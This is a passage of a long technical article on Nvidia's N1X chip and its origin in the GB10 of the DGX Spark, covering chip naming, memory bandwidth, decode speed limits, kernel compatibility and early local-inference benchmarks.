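# Nvidia's N1X chip and its origin in the GB10 of the DGX Spark

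## The chips, their names and how a language model runs on them

The N1X is an Nvidia processor for Windows laptops and small desktop computers. It combines an Arm main processor, the type found in most phones, with a graphics processor from Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Nvidia sells it under the brand name RTX Spark, and PC makers such as ASUS, Dell, HP, Lenovo and Microsoft build the machines. For years before that, anyone who wanted an Nvidia graphics processor in a Windows PC had to pair it with a main processor from AMD or Intel, according to Timm's review for the German site ComputerBase, *RTX Spark (N1X) im Test*.

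The N1X's design is older than its brand name. Nvidia's product page lists the full N1X with 20 CPU cores and 6,144 GPU cores, the same counts as the GB10, the chip inside the DGX Spark, a Linux mini-PC that Nvidia has sold to AI developers since October 2025. DGX Spark owners therefore had a year's head start in finding out what such a chip does well and badly, which is useful for people who want to run AI models on their own computer. N1X laptops and the DGX Spark differ in operating system and power supply, and a laptop that runs its chip at 45 to 80 watts may be slower than the desktop machine, which allows 140 watts.

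### The names

Nvidia has used its chip names inconsistently. In September 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "a new ARM product that's called N1" would go into the DGX Spark, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO Huang says upcoming DGX Spark systems are powered by N1*. The company otherwise calls that computer's chip the GB10. When Nvidia presented RTX Spark in June 2026, HotHardware's *NVIDIA Officially Enters PC Market* (2026) described N1 and N1X as RTX Spark's former codenames. Three months later Nvidia used N1X again when it confirmed two versions of a chip called "RTX Spark N1X" at the IFA trade fair, according to Windows Central's *NVIDIA confirms RTX Spark configurations and availability* (2026).

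Nvidia's product page lists the N1X but not the plain N1. VideoCardz leaked specifications that include the N1, and OC3D's *Nvidia N1 and N1x Laptop chip Specifications Leak* summarizes them. Notebookcheck described the N1 on May 31, 2026 as a cheaper chip for thinner devices.

| Name | Kind of thing | Operating system | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB10 | Chip package with a 20-core Arm CPU and a Blackwell GPU | Linux, in the DGX Spark | Announced January 2025, on sale October 2025 |
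| DGX Spark | Mini-PC for AI developers, built on the GB10 | Linux (Nvidia's DGX OS) | On sale since October 2025 |
| N1X | The GB10 design for Windows PCs, with 20 or 18 CPU cores | Windows 11 | Versions confirmed September 2026, first laptops due that October |
| N1 | Smaller chips with 12 or 10 CPU cores | Windows, according to the leak | Leaked May 2026 |
| RTX Spark | Brand for Windows PCs built on the N1X, and for the chip inside them | Windows 11 | Announced June 2026 |

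### What is on the chip

A system-on-chip is a single package containing parts that a traditional desktop PC spreads over several chips and cards. The two largest parts of the N1X are its CPU and GPU.

The CPU, or central processing unit, runs Windows and ordinary programs. Each core works through a list of instructions quickly and mostly in order, so 20 cores can work through 20 lists at once. In the full N1X, half of the cores are fast and half are slower but save power. Nvidia designed this part of the chip with MediaTek, a company that specializes in Arm-based systems-on-chip (Nvidia, 2026).

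The GPU, or graphics processing unit, gives up much of that versatility so that it can apply the same simple operation to thousands of numbers at once. This suits both drawing game scenes and running language models, which consist almost entirely of multiplications and additions. Nvidia builds its GPUs from a repeating block called the streaming multiprocessor, or SM. In the Blackwell generation, each SM contains 128 CUDA cores (CUDA is Nvidia's system for programming its GPUs) and four Tensor Cores, according to Nvidia's white paper on the architecture. CUDA cores handle a wide range of work. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts RTX Spark processor for Windows laptops, compact desktops* (2026) describes Tensor Cores as suited to a narrower set of tasks, such as running large language models.

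HWCooling's *Blackwell* points out that a CUDA core is only one arithmetic lane, and that the part of a GPU comparable to a CPU core is the whole SM. By that count, the full N1X has 48 GPU cores, each with 128 lanes (48 × 128 = 6,144), and the smaller version with 5,120 CUDA cores has 40. The CUDA core count is still a fair way to compare the sizes of two GPUs of the same generation.

### One pool of memory or two

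The cores hold very little data, so a language model of many gigabytes sits in the computer's memory and the chip has to read it from there. Memory capacity, in gigabytes (GB), determines which models fit. Memory bandwidth, in gigabytes per second (GB/s), is the rate at which the chip can read them.

In a conventional gaming PC, the CPU and GPU have separate memories. The GPU's memory is on the graphics card and is fast but small. Nvidia's RTX 5070 card, which has as many CUDA cores as the full N1X, has 12 GB of memory with a bandwidth of 672 GB/s, according to the white paper. The N1X has up to 128 GB of unified memory, a single pool that both processors use. That is more than ten times as much, but the memory is of a slower type. Nvidia states a bandwidth of 273 GB/s for the GB10, about 40% of the RTX 5070's.

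A model too big for a graphics card's memory can still run, but poorly. *Silicon Showdown* (Javat and Kazakov, 2026) tested models of 70 to 80 billion parameters on an RTX 5090, Nvidia's top consumer card, which has 32 GB of memory. Part of each model had to stay in the PC's main memory, which the card reaches over a connection that carries 32 to 64 GB/s, compared with about 1,800 GB/s for the card's own memory. Speed fell by more than 90% compared with running entirely on the card. The alternative was to compress the models so much that their answers could get worse. Unified memory avoids this choice for models that fit in it.

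Sharing memory between the CPU and GPU also has drawbacks. Windows, the browser and other programs use the same memory as the model, which leaves less for it. Apple's Macs also share memory this way, and *SiliconBench* (2026) reports that as total demand nears the machine's capacity, both the model and the other programs can slow down, or requests to the model can fail. The CPU and GPU share memory bandwidth too. In *Ripple*, Zhang and Ma (2026) ran a language model on a DGX Spark's GPU alongside typical robotics tasks on its CPU, and the CPU tasks took 1.7 to 2.5 times as long as they did alone. The same test on a server whose GPU had separate memory showed no such slowdown. Manufacturers solder this kind of memory next to the processor, so a buyer can't add memory to a 32 GB machine later.

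### What happens when a model answers

Training produces a model, and inference is the use of the finished model. Local inference means running the model on one's own machine instead of sending each question to a company's servers. Prompts then stay private, and no provider charges for each answer. This works only with models whose developers let people download them, as DeepSeek and Meta have done.

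A downloaded language model is mainly a file of weights (also called parameters), the numbers that the model learned in training. In the common 16-bit format, each weight takes two bytes, so a model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 GB. One with 70 billion takes up 140 GB, too much for any N1X. Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits, which loses some accuracy. At 4 bits per weight, the two models shrink to about 4 GB and 35 GB.

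FP4 is a 4-bit format that Blackwell's Tensor Cores can calculate in directly. Nvidia's headline figure for the N1X, "up to 1 petaflop" (a million billion operations per second), is for FP4 calculations. The white paper's figures for the RTX 5070, which has the same number of SMs, suggest that this number assumes sparsity, a shortcut that skips weights set to zero in a regular pattern. The RTX 5070 reaches 988 trillion FP4 operations per second with sparsity and 494 trillion without it.

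A language model processes text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. It works in two phases that strain the hardware in different ways, as Patel and Singh (2026) explain in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*.

The first phase is prefill, in which the model processes the prompt. All the prompt's tokens are available from the start, so the GPU can fetch a weight once and use it on many of them. Speed is therefore limited mainly by arithmetic, and a petaflop helps. Prefill causes the pause before an answer begins, and the pause grows with the length of the prompt.

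The model then writes its answer one token at a time, a stage called decode. Each token depends on the one before it, so the chip must read the weights again for every token, and it uses each weight only once per pass. Reading the weights therefore takes much longer than the arithmetic. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) gives figures for a 7-billion-weight model on the A100, an older data-center GPU. The A100's arithmetic speed would allow on the order of 10,000 tokens per second, but its memory speed limits a single user to about 145.

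During both phases, the model also stores intermediate results for the text so far in a key-value cache, so it doesn't have to process the whole conversation again for each token. The cache grows with the conversation. Patel and Singh calculate that for Meta's Llama 3 8B, it takes up about 0.5 GB at 4,000 tokens and 17 GB at 128,000, which is more than the model's weights.

### The ceiling on decode speed

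If every token requires one pass through the weights, the fastest possible decode for one user follows from a single division:

**maximum tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of weights read per token**

A chip that reads 300 GB/s takes a twentieth of a second to read a model's 15 GB of weights. It has to read them once for each token, so it can generate at most 20 tokens per second. Quantizing the weights from 16 bits to 4 would shrink the model to 3.75 GB and raise that limit to 80, whereas adding CUDA cores would not raise it. Patel and Singh consider this fourfold gain worth more than a new generation of hardware.

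Dividing a device's memory bandwidth by its capacity gives the number of times per second it could read its entire memory. Zhang and Ma list this figure for a range of devices, including 56 for the RTX 5090 and about two for the DGX Spark. A model that filled the DGX Spark's 128 GB and used all its weights for every token would therefore write about two tokens per second, slower than most people read.

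Mixture-of-experts models avoid much of this problem, which makes them well suited to a machine with plenty of memory but modest bandwidth. Such a model divides most of its weights into groups, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. All the experts have to stay in memory, since the next token may need different ones, but the chip reads only the selected ones. Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, one of the models Javat and Kazakov tested, has 80 billion weights and uses about 3 billion per token. At 4 bits per weight, it occupies about 40 GB, but the chip reads only about 1.5 GB for each token. The 300 GB/s chip can therefore generate at most 200 tokens per second, compared with 7.5 for a model of the same size that uses all its weights for every token.

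Real speeds are lower than the ceiling. In *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, Chen (2026) measured a case almost identical to the round-number example above, running Qwen-2.5-7B, with 15.2 GB of weights, on Nvidia's L4, a small data-center card with 300 GB/s of memory bandwidth. Each token took 62 to 64 milliseconds, compared with a theoretical minimum of 51. That is about 16 tokens per second, or about 80% of the ceiling.

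Actual speeds fall below the ceiling for several reasons. Memory rarely delivers its rated bandwidth. On the GB10, Zhang and Ma measured between 190 and 257 of the stated 273 GB/s, depending on the access pattern. The chip also has to read the key-value cache along with the weights, which slows long conversations. For Mistral-7B on the L4, Chen found that speed fell from 74% of the ceiling with 2,048 tokens of context to 35% with 16,384, even though this version of the ceiling already allowed for the cache. There is also a small delay each time the CPU sends the GPU new work. Removing most of that delay raised speed by 3% on the L4 and by 26% on the H100, a data-center GPU with eleven times the bandwidth. Without that fix, the H100 reached only 27% of its ceiling. The simple rule therefore works better for slower memory, such as the N1X's. It should be less reliable for mixture-of-experts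 models, where reading the weights takes so few milliseconds that a fixed delay matters more.

The speedup from quantization also depends on the software. Chen ran 4-bit versions of the same Qwen model on the L4 with three different programs. The model ran 3.6 times as fast as the 16-bit original with one program, close to the fourfold gain the rule predicts, and 1.4 times as fast with another. With the third it was only about 5% faster, because that program converted the weights back to 16 bits before calculating with them.

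All of this applies to one user waiting for one answer. If several requests run at the same time, the GPU can fetch each weight once and apply it to all of them, which uses arithmetic units that would otherwise sit idle. This is called batching. When Chen went from one request to four on the H100, each step took 25% longer but produced four tokens instead of one, so total output rose 3.2-fold. The gain is limited because every request needs its own key-value cache, which takes up memory and time to read, and because requests in a mixture-of-experts model may use different experts and so share fewer weights. Batching doesn't help a person chatting with a single model, but it may help a lot when someone runs several AI agents in parallel on the same machine.

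## 2025: how GB10 was built and what it took from data-center chips

Nvidia announced the GB10 on January 6, 2025, at the CES trade show in Las Vegas, as the chip for a small desktop computer then called Project DIGITS. Nvidia said the computer would have 128 GB of memory, enough for models of up to 200 billion parameters, and would go on sale in May, starting at $3,000. It described the chip as a Blackwell GPU connected to a Grace CPU. Both names came from Nvidia's data-center business, where Grace is an Arm server processor and "Grace Blackwell" systems pair that processor with B200 GPUs.

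In March 2025, Nvidia renamed the computer DGX Spark and presented it together with the DGX Station, a much larger desktop machine. Nvidia said in its announcement that both bring to the desktop an architecture "previously only available in the data center". This is a fair description of the DGX Station, whose GB300 chip combines a Grace CPU with the Blackwell Ultra, Nvidia's top server GPU at the time, but it applies to only some parts of the DGX Spark.

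Nvidia explained the GB10's design in August 2025 at Hot Chips, a conference for chip engineers. Most of the figures in this section come from Nvidia's slides for that talk (2025). The DGX Spark went on sale in October, five months later than planned.

The design was finished well before that. TechInsights, a company that takes chips apart and photographs them, found the marking "MEDIATEK 28AUG2024" on the CPU half of a GB10, according to its *Technical Report* (2026). Such a date usually shows when engineers completed the layout, in this case four months before the announcement and almost fourteen months before the first sales. The GPU half is marked 2024, according to TechInsights' *NVIDIA GB10 Superchip (from DGX Spark) Floorplan Analysis* (2026). ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Outlines GB10 SoC Architecture at Hot Chips 2025* (2025) reports that the first version of the silicon worked without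 corrections. If so, a chip redesign did not cause the delay from May to October.

Work on a Windows version may be just as old. Mujtaba wrote in *NVIDIA's RTX Spark Is a Direct Shot at the PC Market* (June 2026) that the RTX Spark project had started three years earlier with Microsoft, Arm and MediaTek. That would be about a year before the date on the CPU die.

### Two dies and the link between them

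The GB10 consists of two pieces of silicon, called dies, side by side in one package. The S-die contains the CPU, the memory controller and the connections for displays, USB and storage. The G-die contains the GPU and the circuits that encode and decode video. TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, makes both on a 3-nanometer process. ServeTheHome concluded that this process made the GB10 technically the most advanced Blackwell product up to then, so it was ahead of the server chips in manufacturing.

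TSMC connects GB10's dies through a thin layer of fine wiring, using a packaging method called CoWoS-R. TechInsights had never before found this method in a product on sale, according to its *NVIDIA GB10 Superchip (from DGX Spark) Advanced Packaging (Chiplet) Analysis* (2025).

MediaTek designed the S-die and Nvidia the G-die. MediaTek (2025) describes itself as the largest supplier of chips for smartphones, smart TVs and Arm-based Chromebooks, all products in which power consumption matters. According to HWCooling's *GB10 or N1X?*, the only Nvidia blocks on the S-die are the display controller and the interface to the GPU. HWCooling expects that MediaTek derived the rest from blocks in its earlier Arm chips. TechInsights' *NVIDIA GB10 Superchip CPU Analysis* raises the question of whether MediaTek made the die for Nvidia or adapted an existing one, but does not answer it publicly. Since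 the die includes Nvidia's interface, MediaTek must at least have laid out the die for this project, even if most of the blocks were not new.

That interface, NVLink-C2C (for "chip-to-chip"), does come from the data center. Nvidia's servers use it to connect Grace to the GPUs, at up to 900 GB/s in the GB300. The GB10 has a low-power version that carries about 600 GB/s in both directions combined. Nvidia says this is five times the speed of PCIe 5.0, the usual connection for graphics cards. If the two directions are equally fast, each carries about 300 GB/s, almost exactly as much as the GB10's memory can deliver.

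The speed of the link matters because the memory controller is on MediaTek's die. The GPU has its own 24 MB cache, and any data not in it must cross the link, according to heise online's *Nvidia publishes details of the powerful GB10 combination processor*. A language model's weights are hundreds or thousands of times larger than that cache, so during decode nearly all of them travel through MediaTek's die and over the link again for each token. ServeTheHome notes that Nvidia depended on MediaTek for a fast and reliable memory system.

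The link also keeps memory consistent between the two processors, a property called coherence. Both keep copies of recently used data in their caches, and if the CPU changes a number, the GB10's hardware prevents the GPU from using an old copy. Programs don't need to copy data back and forth or empty the caches at the right moment. Nvidia's server systems are also coherent, and this is much of what Nvidia means by the "Grace-Blackwell programming model", which it lists among the features that the GB10 inherited.

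### The CPU shares little with Grace except the name

The GB10's CPU has ten Cortex-X925 cores and ten Cortex-A725 cores, according to Nvidia's *Hardware Overview* in the DGX Spark user guide. The X925 is Arm's fast core, and the A725 is a smaller one that saves power. The cores form two clusters of ten. Each core has a private cache, and the cores in each cluster share a 16 MB cache. Another 16 MB cache serves the whole chip, so the CPU and other parts can exchange data without using main memory.

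Arm designs its Cortex cores for phones and PCs. The server version of Grace has 72 cores of the same type, from Arm's Neoverse family for data centers. A mixture of fast and power-efficient cores makes much more sense in a laptop that spends most of its day on light work than in a server that is always busy.

The GB10's CPU and the data-center Grace both run Arm programs, so software compiled on a DGX Spark can usually run on a Grace server. An ordinary PC with an Intel or AMD processor doesn't offer this. Little besides the shared instruction set and the NVLink interface justifies calling the GB10's CPU "Grace". Mujtaba's description of the cores as "custom-designed by MediaTek" is also misleading, because they are standard Arm designs. MediaTek's own work was in how it built the cores and in the caches, memory controller and wiring around them.

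### Memory from laptops, not from servers

The memory is LPDDR5X, a type that manufacturers developed for phones and thin laptops. Its bandwidth follows from the width of the connection and the number of transfers per second. The GB10's connection is 256 bits wide, so each transfer moves 32 bytes:

**32 bytes × 8.533 billion transfers per second = 273 GB/s**

This is the figure in Nvidia's documentation for the DGX Spark. At Hot Chips, Nvidia gave about 301 GB/s, because the GB10 supports memory with up to 9.4 billion transfers per second, 10% faster than the memory Nvidia installed in the DGX Spark. Using the faster memory would raise the ceiling on decode speed by the same 10%.

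Server GPUs use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory dies placed right beside the GPU. The Blackwell Ultra GPU has eight stacks that hold 288 GB and deliver up to 8,000 GB/s, about 29 times the DGX Spark's bandwidth and a little over twice its capacity. For a person waiting for an answer, this bandwidth gap matters more than any other difference between the GB10 and a data-center chip. If a model has 40 GB of weights and uses all of them for every token, bandwidth limits it to 200 tokens per second on the server GPU and about 7 on the DGX Spark.

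Servers with Grace also contain LPDDR5X as the CPU's memory, but their GPUs have HBM as well. One can therefore think of the GB10 as a Grace Blackwell system without the HBM, in which the GPU uses the CPU's memory. *Understanding NVIDIA Grace-Blackwell Unified Memory Through Placement-Controlled Microbenchmarks* (2026) examined how speed on a GB200, a server module with one Grace CPU and two B200 GPUs, depends on which of the two memories holds the data. The study used a DGX Spark only to check that the test programs worked, since its single pool of memory leaves no placements to compare. For the same reason, a developer who moves a program from a DGX Spark to a server could overlook that its data is in the slower LPDDR5X.

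The single pool has another weakness that Nvidia's servers largely avoid. Zhang and Ma found that the GB10 can't reserve part of the bandwidth for the CPU or the GPU. The split seems to depend on how many memory requests each side has under way. Lowering the GPU's clock speed slowed its work but freed little bandwidth. Limiting the GPU to fewer SMs freed some, but the CPU cores couldn't use all of it when both sides were reading as fast as possible. Nvidia's monitoring tool, DCGM, also returned no reading for memory activity, so users can't easily tell when contention has slowed a program.

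### The network controller and the power limit

The DGX Spark's network controller, a ConnectX-7, is data-center equipment. ServeTheHome compares it to a server card with two 200-gigabit ports and notes that used ConnectX-7 cards sell for more than $900 on eBay. Two DGX Sparks can connect through it to share a model too large for one. Nvidia says a pair can handle models of up to 405 billion parameters.

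The GB10 connects to the ConnectX-7 controller over eight PCIe 5.0 lanes. The lanes support 200 gigabits (25 GB) per second in total, so the two ports can't both run at full speed. This is less than a tenth of the GB10's memory bandwidth, so linking two machines works best if each keeps its part of the weights and sends only intermediate results to the other. The ConnectX-7 is a separate chip on the circuit board, so a manufacturer can leave it out of another computer built around the same processor.

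The GB10 has a power limit of 140 watts, which covers both the CPU and the GPU. The DGX Spark's power supply delivers 240 watts, and the other 100 are for the network controller, the SSD and USB devices, according to Nvidia's *DGX Spark Power Clarification*. Nvidia's command-line tool nvidia-smi shows only the GPU's share, so a reading well below 140 watts doesn't necessarily mean the chip is running below its limit.

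### The GPU belongs to the GeForce family

Chips and Cheese's *Inside Nvidia GB10's Memory Subsystem, from the CPU Side* notes that the GPU has 48 SMs, the same number as the GeForce RTX 5070. Nvidia's Hot Chips slides describe it as having the same architecture as the GB100, the die in the B200, but Nvidia's documentation for programmers describes the architecture differently.

Nvidia assigns every GPU a version number, called the compute capability, that identifies the features its hardware supports. The B200 has 10.0, GeForce RTX 50 cards have 12.0 and the GB10 has 12.1. A higher number doesn't mean a more powerful chip. Programmers also write these numbers as SM100, SM120 and SM121, and use SM10x for the 10.x group and SM12x for the 12.x group. The table combines figures from Nvidia's *Compute Capabilities* with the differences in matrix instructions explained below.

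| | GB10 | GeForce RTX 50 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute capability | 12.1 | 12.0 | 10.0 |
| Shared memory per SM | up to 100 KB | up to 100 KB | up to 228 KB |
| Threads per SM | 1,536 | 1,536 | 2,048 |
| 64-bit arithmetic, relative to 32-bit | 1/64 | 1/64 | 1/2 |
| FP4 in the Tensor Cores | yes | yes | yes |
| Instructions for the fastest matrix work | mma.sync | mma.sync | tcgen05.mma |
| Tensor memory | no | no | yes |

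The GB10 matches the GeForce cards in every row below the version number. Shared memory is a small, very fast store inside each SM where programs keep the data they are working on, and the B200 has more than twice as much as the GB10. The GB10's weak 64-bit arithmetic makes no difference to language models, which use much shorter numbers, but it makes the chip a poor substitute for a server GPU in many scientific simulations.

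The GPU also has ray-tracing cores for graphics and supports DLSS, Nvidia's method of using AI to raise frame rates in games. In the forum thread *DGX Spark (SM121) Software Support is Severely Lacking*, an Nvidia employee said the GB10 lacks the B200's matrix instructions because ray tracing and DLSS needed the space.

### Does the GB10 have tensor memory?

Tensor memory, or TMEM, is memory inside each SM of the B200 that holds the running totals of a matrix multiplication. *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture* (Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran, 2025) lists it among the B200's significant advances. Nvidia's Hot Chips slides include TMEM among the features that the GB10 inherits from data-center chips, and Mujtaba repeated this in 2026. But DGX Spark owners who tried to use it got error messages.

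Programs access tensor memory through instructions whose names begin with "tcgen05". The manual for PTX, the low-level language of Nvidia's GPUs, lists the chips that accept these instructions, and a user reproduced the list in the forum thread *Does B200 / 5090 support tcgen05.ld.red ?*. It includes the 100, 101, 103 and 110 families but no chip whose number begins with 12. *NVIDIA Blackwell*, in the documentation of the widely used GPU programming language Triton, also limits tensor memory operations to SM10x and SM11x chips.

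Nvidia's *NVFP4 Performance Update*, an official statement for DGX Spark owners from April 2026, confirms that the GB10 uses the older "mma" instructions instead of tcgen05. According to a reply in another thread, *Dearest CUTLASS TEAM, When the hell are you going to properly fix*, tcgen05 and the tensor memory behind it exist only in data-center Blackwell chips and the SM110 family, not in the GB10 or the RTX 50 series.

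So the GB10 has no tensor memory that a program can use, and the Hot Chips slide is wrong on this point. The error might come from a mix-up of names. The GB10 does have a Tensor Memory Accelerator (TMA), which moves blocks of data from main memory into shared memory. The TMA is unrelated to tensor memory, and Nvidia's previous generation of server GPUs already had it.

Developers were also angry because Nvidia advertises "5th Generation Tensor Cores" for the GB10, and many buyers took "tcgen05" to be short for that. Nvidia replied in its statement that the instruction names differ because of compatibility with older chips, not because the generations differ. Nvidia is right about FP4, which the GB10's Tensor Cores do handle in hardware, but it plays down how differently the two kinds of instruction work. A program written for one has to be redesigned for the other.

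### What this means for software written for the B200

A GPU kernel is a small program that performs one operation on the GPU, such as multiplying two matrices. Programs like vLLM and SGLang, which many developers use to run language models, contain large collections of kernels. Much of a GPU's speed in practice depends on how well these kernels fit its hardware.

Colfax Research's *NVFP4 Blockscaled GEMM on NVIDIA RTX Pro Blackwell GPUs (SM12x)* describes how matrix multiplication differs on the two kinds of chip. On the B200, a single thread starts a multiplication and can do something else while the Tensor Cores work. The Tensor Cores take their inputs from shared memory and tensor memory and keep the totals in tensor memory. A typical kernel therefore uses one group of threads to start multiplications while other groups fetch the next data and write out results.

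On the GB10, a group of 32 threads first copies the inputs for each multiplication into registers, the small storage that each thread can use directly. The threads then have to start the multiplication together and wait for it to finish. The totals also go into registers, so each instruction can handle only a small piece of the matrix. With FP4 numbers, one instruction produces a block of 16 by 8 results. A kernel needs several groups of threads doing this at once to keep the Tensor Cores busy.

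Colfax Research concludes that matrix kernels for the B200 don't run on the GB10. Kernels for Ampere and Ada, the GeForce generations before Blackwell, do run, often reasonably fast, because they use the same kind of instruction, but they lack newer features such as FP4. Even a B200 kernel rewritten with the right instructions may need more changes, because it may require 227 KB of shared memory for a block of threads, while the GB10 allows 99 KB.

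Some software compiled for the B200 also runs on the GB10. Nvidia's compiler has three targets for the B200. Code for the plain target, "compute_100", avoids the B200's special features and runs on all later GPUs, including the GB10. Code for "compute_100f" runs only on the B200's family, and code for "compute_100a" runs only on chips with compute capability 10.0. The fastest matrix kernels need one of these two restricted targets. The GB10's own family target, "compute_120f", also covers GeForce RTX 50 cards, so the GB10 can use kernels written for gaming cards. This should help its long-term support, since there are far more of those cards than DGX Sparks.

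In January 2026, a customer with four DGX Sparks complained on Nvidia's forum that Triton treated the GB10 like an Ampere chip and that vLLM needed a setting that slowed it by 20 to 30%. The Nvidia employee who replied called the Ampere kernels a compatibility feature and not a permanent solution, and said that the GB10 already had the same software support as the RTX 50 series. By April, Nvidia had contributed better FP4 code to FlashInfer, a library of kernels that vLLM uses, and an outside developer, Luke Alonso, had written faster kernels for mixture-of-experts models on the GB10 and RTX 50 cards.

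The problem can recur with new models. *Inkling on Two DGX Sparks* describes running a model called Inkling in vLLM 0.28. Its standard attention kernel, FlashAttention 4, doesn't work on the GB10, and the workaround was to select the code path for Hopper, Nvidia's server generation before Blackwell. GLM-5.3-Flash had needed the same workaround. A model may therefore run on B200 servers on the day it is released, but on the GB10 only after someone finds a workaround.

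Missing kernels should slow prefill more than decode, because only prefill depends mainly on Tensor Core speed. A kernel that leaves half of that speed unused can double the wait before an answer begins.

### What "1 petaflop" leaves for ordinary work

Since January 2025, Nvidia has advertised the GB10 as delivering 1 petaflop, or 1,000 trillion operations per second. That figure is theoretical and applies to FP4 with sparsity, according to a footnote on Nvidia's DGX Spark support page.

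Nvidia's version of FP4 is called NVFP4. With 4 bits, a number can only be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, or the negative of one of these. These values alone would be too coarse for a language model, so every 16 numbers share an 8-bit scale factor, which the Tensor Cores multiply by as they calculate. The scale factors add half a bit per weight, so a model with 200 billion weights, the largest that Nvidia recommends for a single DGX Spark, takes up 112.5 GB instead of the 100 GB it would need without them. That leaves little of the machine's 128 GB of memory for the operating system and the key-value cache.

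Sparsity doubles the figure, but only for models in which half of the weights are zero. Developers have to prepare a model for this, usually with further training to recover lost accuracy, and few of the models people download have been prepared this way. For the rest, the limit is about 500 trillion operations per second.

Nvidia's Hot Chips slides list the Blackwell Ultra GPU's speed as 15 petaflops "dense", meaning without sparsity. A few slides later, the GB10's speed appears as 1,000 trillion operations per second, or 1 petaflop, with no such label. The GB10 figure assumes sparsity, so the server GPU is about 30 times as fast on a like-for-like basis, not 15 times.

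The speed falls again with longer number formats. Nvidia's *Blackwell SM100 GEMMs*, part of the documentation for its matrix library CUTLASS, lists FP4 instructions on RTX 50 cards as twice as fast as 8-bit ones. For the GB10 this implies about 250 trillion operations per second with 8-bit numbers and, if the pattern continues, about 125 trillion with 16-bit numbers. This matters even to people who only use 4-bit models, because many popular 4-bit formats are not FP4, and programs have to convert their weights to a longer format before multiplying. Work that doesn't use the Tensor Cores gets 31 trillion operations per second, about 3% of the advertised number.

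Even these figures are upper limits. Reaching 31 trillion operations per second requires all 6,144 CUDA cores to run at about 2.5 GHz and complete two operations per cycle. The RTX 5070 reaches the same figure, according to heise online's *Nvidia's N1X processor*, but it has its own power budget, while the GB10's GPU shares 140 watts with 20 CPU cores. The forum post *SM121 CUTLASS Kernel Optimization Results* reports that a developer who tuned FP4 kernels for the DGX Spark measured 356 trillion operations per second. That is about 70% of the limit without sparsity and a little over a third of a petaflop.

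The next table sets the GB10's arithmetic beside its memory.

| | GB10 in the DGX Spark | GeForce RTX 5070 | Blackwell Ultra GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 128 GB, shared with the CPU | 12 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 273 GB/s | 672 GB/s | 8,000 GB/s |
| FP4 operations per second, without sparsity | about 500 trillion | 494 trillion | 15,000 trillion |
| Times per second it can read its whole memory | 2 | 56 | 28 |

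The GB10 has about a thirtieth of the server GPU's arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth. The ratio of speed to bandwidth is therefore nearly the same on both chips, so a workload limited by memory bandwidth on one is likely to be limited by it on the other. Nvidia scaled down memory capacity much less, to 44% of the server GPU's.

A single user needs very little of the petaflop during decode. At 273 GB/s, the GB10 can read about 546 billion 4-bit weights per second. Each weight needs one multiplication and one addition, which makes 1.1 trillion operations per second, or 0.2% of what the Tensor Cores can do in FP4 without sparsity. In prefill, arithmetic becomes the limit when a prompt exceeds about 460 tokens, at least for a model that uses all its weights for every token. The Tensor Cores are therefore valuable for processing long documents or a lot of code, but make almost no difference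 for short questions.

### How far "data-center-derived" is accurate

The description best fits the GB10's programming environment. A developer can write a program with CUDA and PyTorch on Arm Linux, using memory that the CPU and GPU share coherently, test it on a DGX Spark and expect it to run on a Grace Blackwell server. Nvidia's promise in March 2025 that this move would take "virtually no code changes" is reasonable for such programs. It doesn't hold for people who write or tune kernels, because the kernels that make a B200 fast can't run on the GB10. Developers also can't use a DGX Spark to predict how fast a program will run on the server.

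The description is much less accurate for the silicon. NVLink-C2C is a data-center technology, and the GB10 shares the NVFP4 format with server chips, but GeForce cards support it too. The GPU is close to a GeForce RTX 5070 with a different memory system. The CPU cores are a type Arm designs for phones and PCs, and the memory is a type used in laptops. The most valuable piece of server hardware in the DGX Spark, the ConnectX-7, isn't part of the GB10.

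Nvidia's engineers seem to have had an ordinary PC in mind for the GB10 from early on, not only a Linux machine for AI developers. The chip can drive four displays, has ray-tracing cores instead of the B200's matrix instructions, and supports a TPM, the security module that Windows 11 requires. Nvidia could have included all of these for a workstation, but MediaTek's low-power design also suggests an ordinary PC.

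## October 2025 to spring 2026: what the DGX Spark showed about local inference

Once the DGX Spark and similar GB10 computers from ASUS, HP, Lenovo and others went on sale, reviewers and owners could measure how fast the chip runs language models. Until the first N1X laptops arrived, these measurements were the best evidence of what a Windows PC with this design could do.

### Three early tests

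LMSYS's *NVIDIA DGX Spark In-Depth Review* appeared on October 13, 2025. LMSYS, which develops the SGLang software, had received the machine from Nvidia in advance. LMSYS ran an 8-bit version of Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model that uses all of its 70 billion weights for every token. Prefill reached 803 tokens per second and decode reached 2.7. The review gives no prompt length and warns that software support was still at an early stage.

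Ten days later, Ollama, which makes a popular program of the same name for running models at home, published a test with a clearer method, *NVIDIA DGX Spark performance* (2025). The test ran each model ten times, asking for a summary of the first 200 lines of *A Tale of Two Cities* and stopping after 500 tokens. Caching was turned off so that later runs couldn't reuse earlier work. Llama 3.1 70B, this time in a 4-bit format called q4_K_M, generated 4.4 tokens per second. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, a mixture-of-experts model with 117 billion weights that uses about 5.1 billion of them per token, reached 1,169 tokens per second in prefill and 41 in decode.

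The third test used llama.cpp, an open-source program for running models on ordinary computers. JetsonHacks' *llama.cpp on NVIDIA DGX Spark* (2025) records the results from the project's GitHub discussion in mid-October. Each model processed a 2,048-token prompt and generated 32 tokens. For gpt-oss-120b, prefill reached 1,689 tokens per second and decode reached 52.9. Nvidia used the same program and prompt length with a 128-token answer, and got 1,725 for prefill and 55.4 for decode.

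### How close decode came to the ceiling

The GB10's memory bandwidth sets a ceiling for each of these decode speeds. In the 8-bit format, Llama 3.1 70B has about 70 GB of weights:

**273 GB/s ÷ 70 GB = 3.9 tokens per second**

The 4-bit version takes up about 42.5 GB, more than half as much, because q4_K_M keeps some weights at higher precision. Its ceiling is therefore 6.4 tokens per second. The gpt-oss-120b file in the llama.cpp test stores 116.8 billion weights in 63.4 GB, or 0.54 bytes per weight. For 5.1 billion weights, that makes about 2.77 GB per token:

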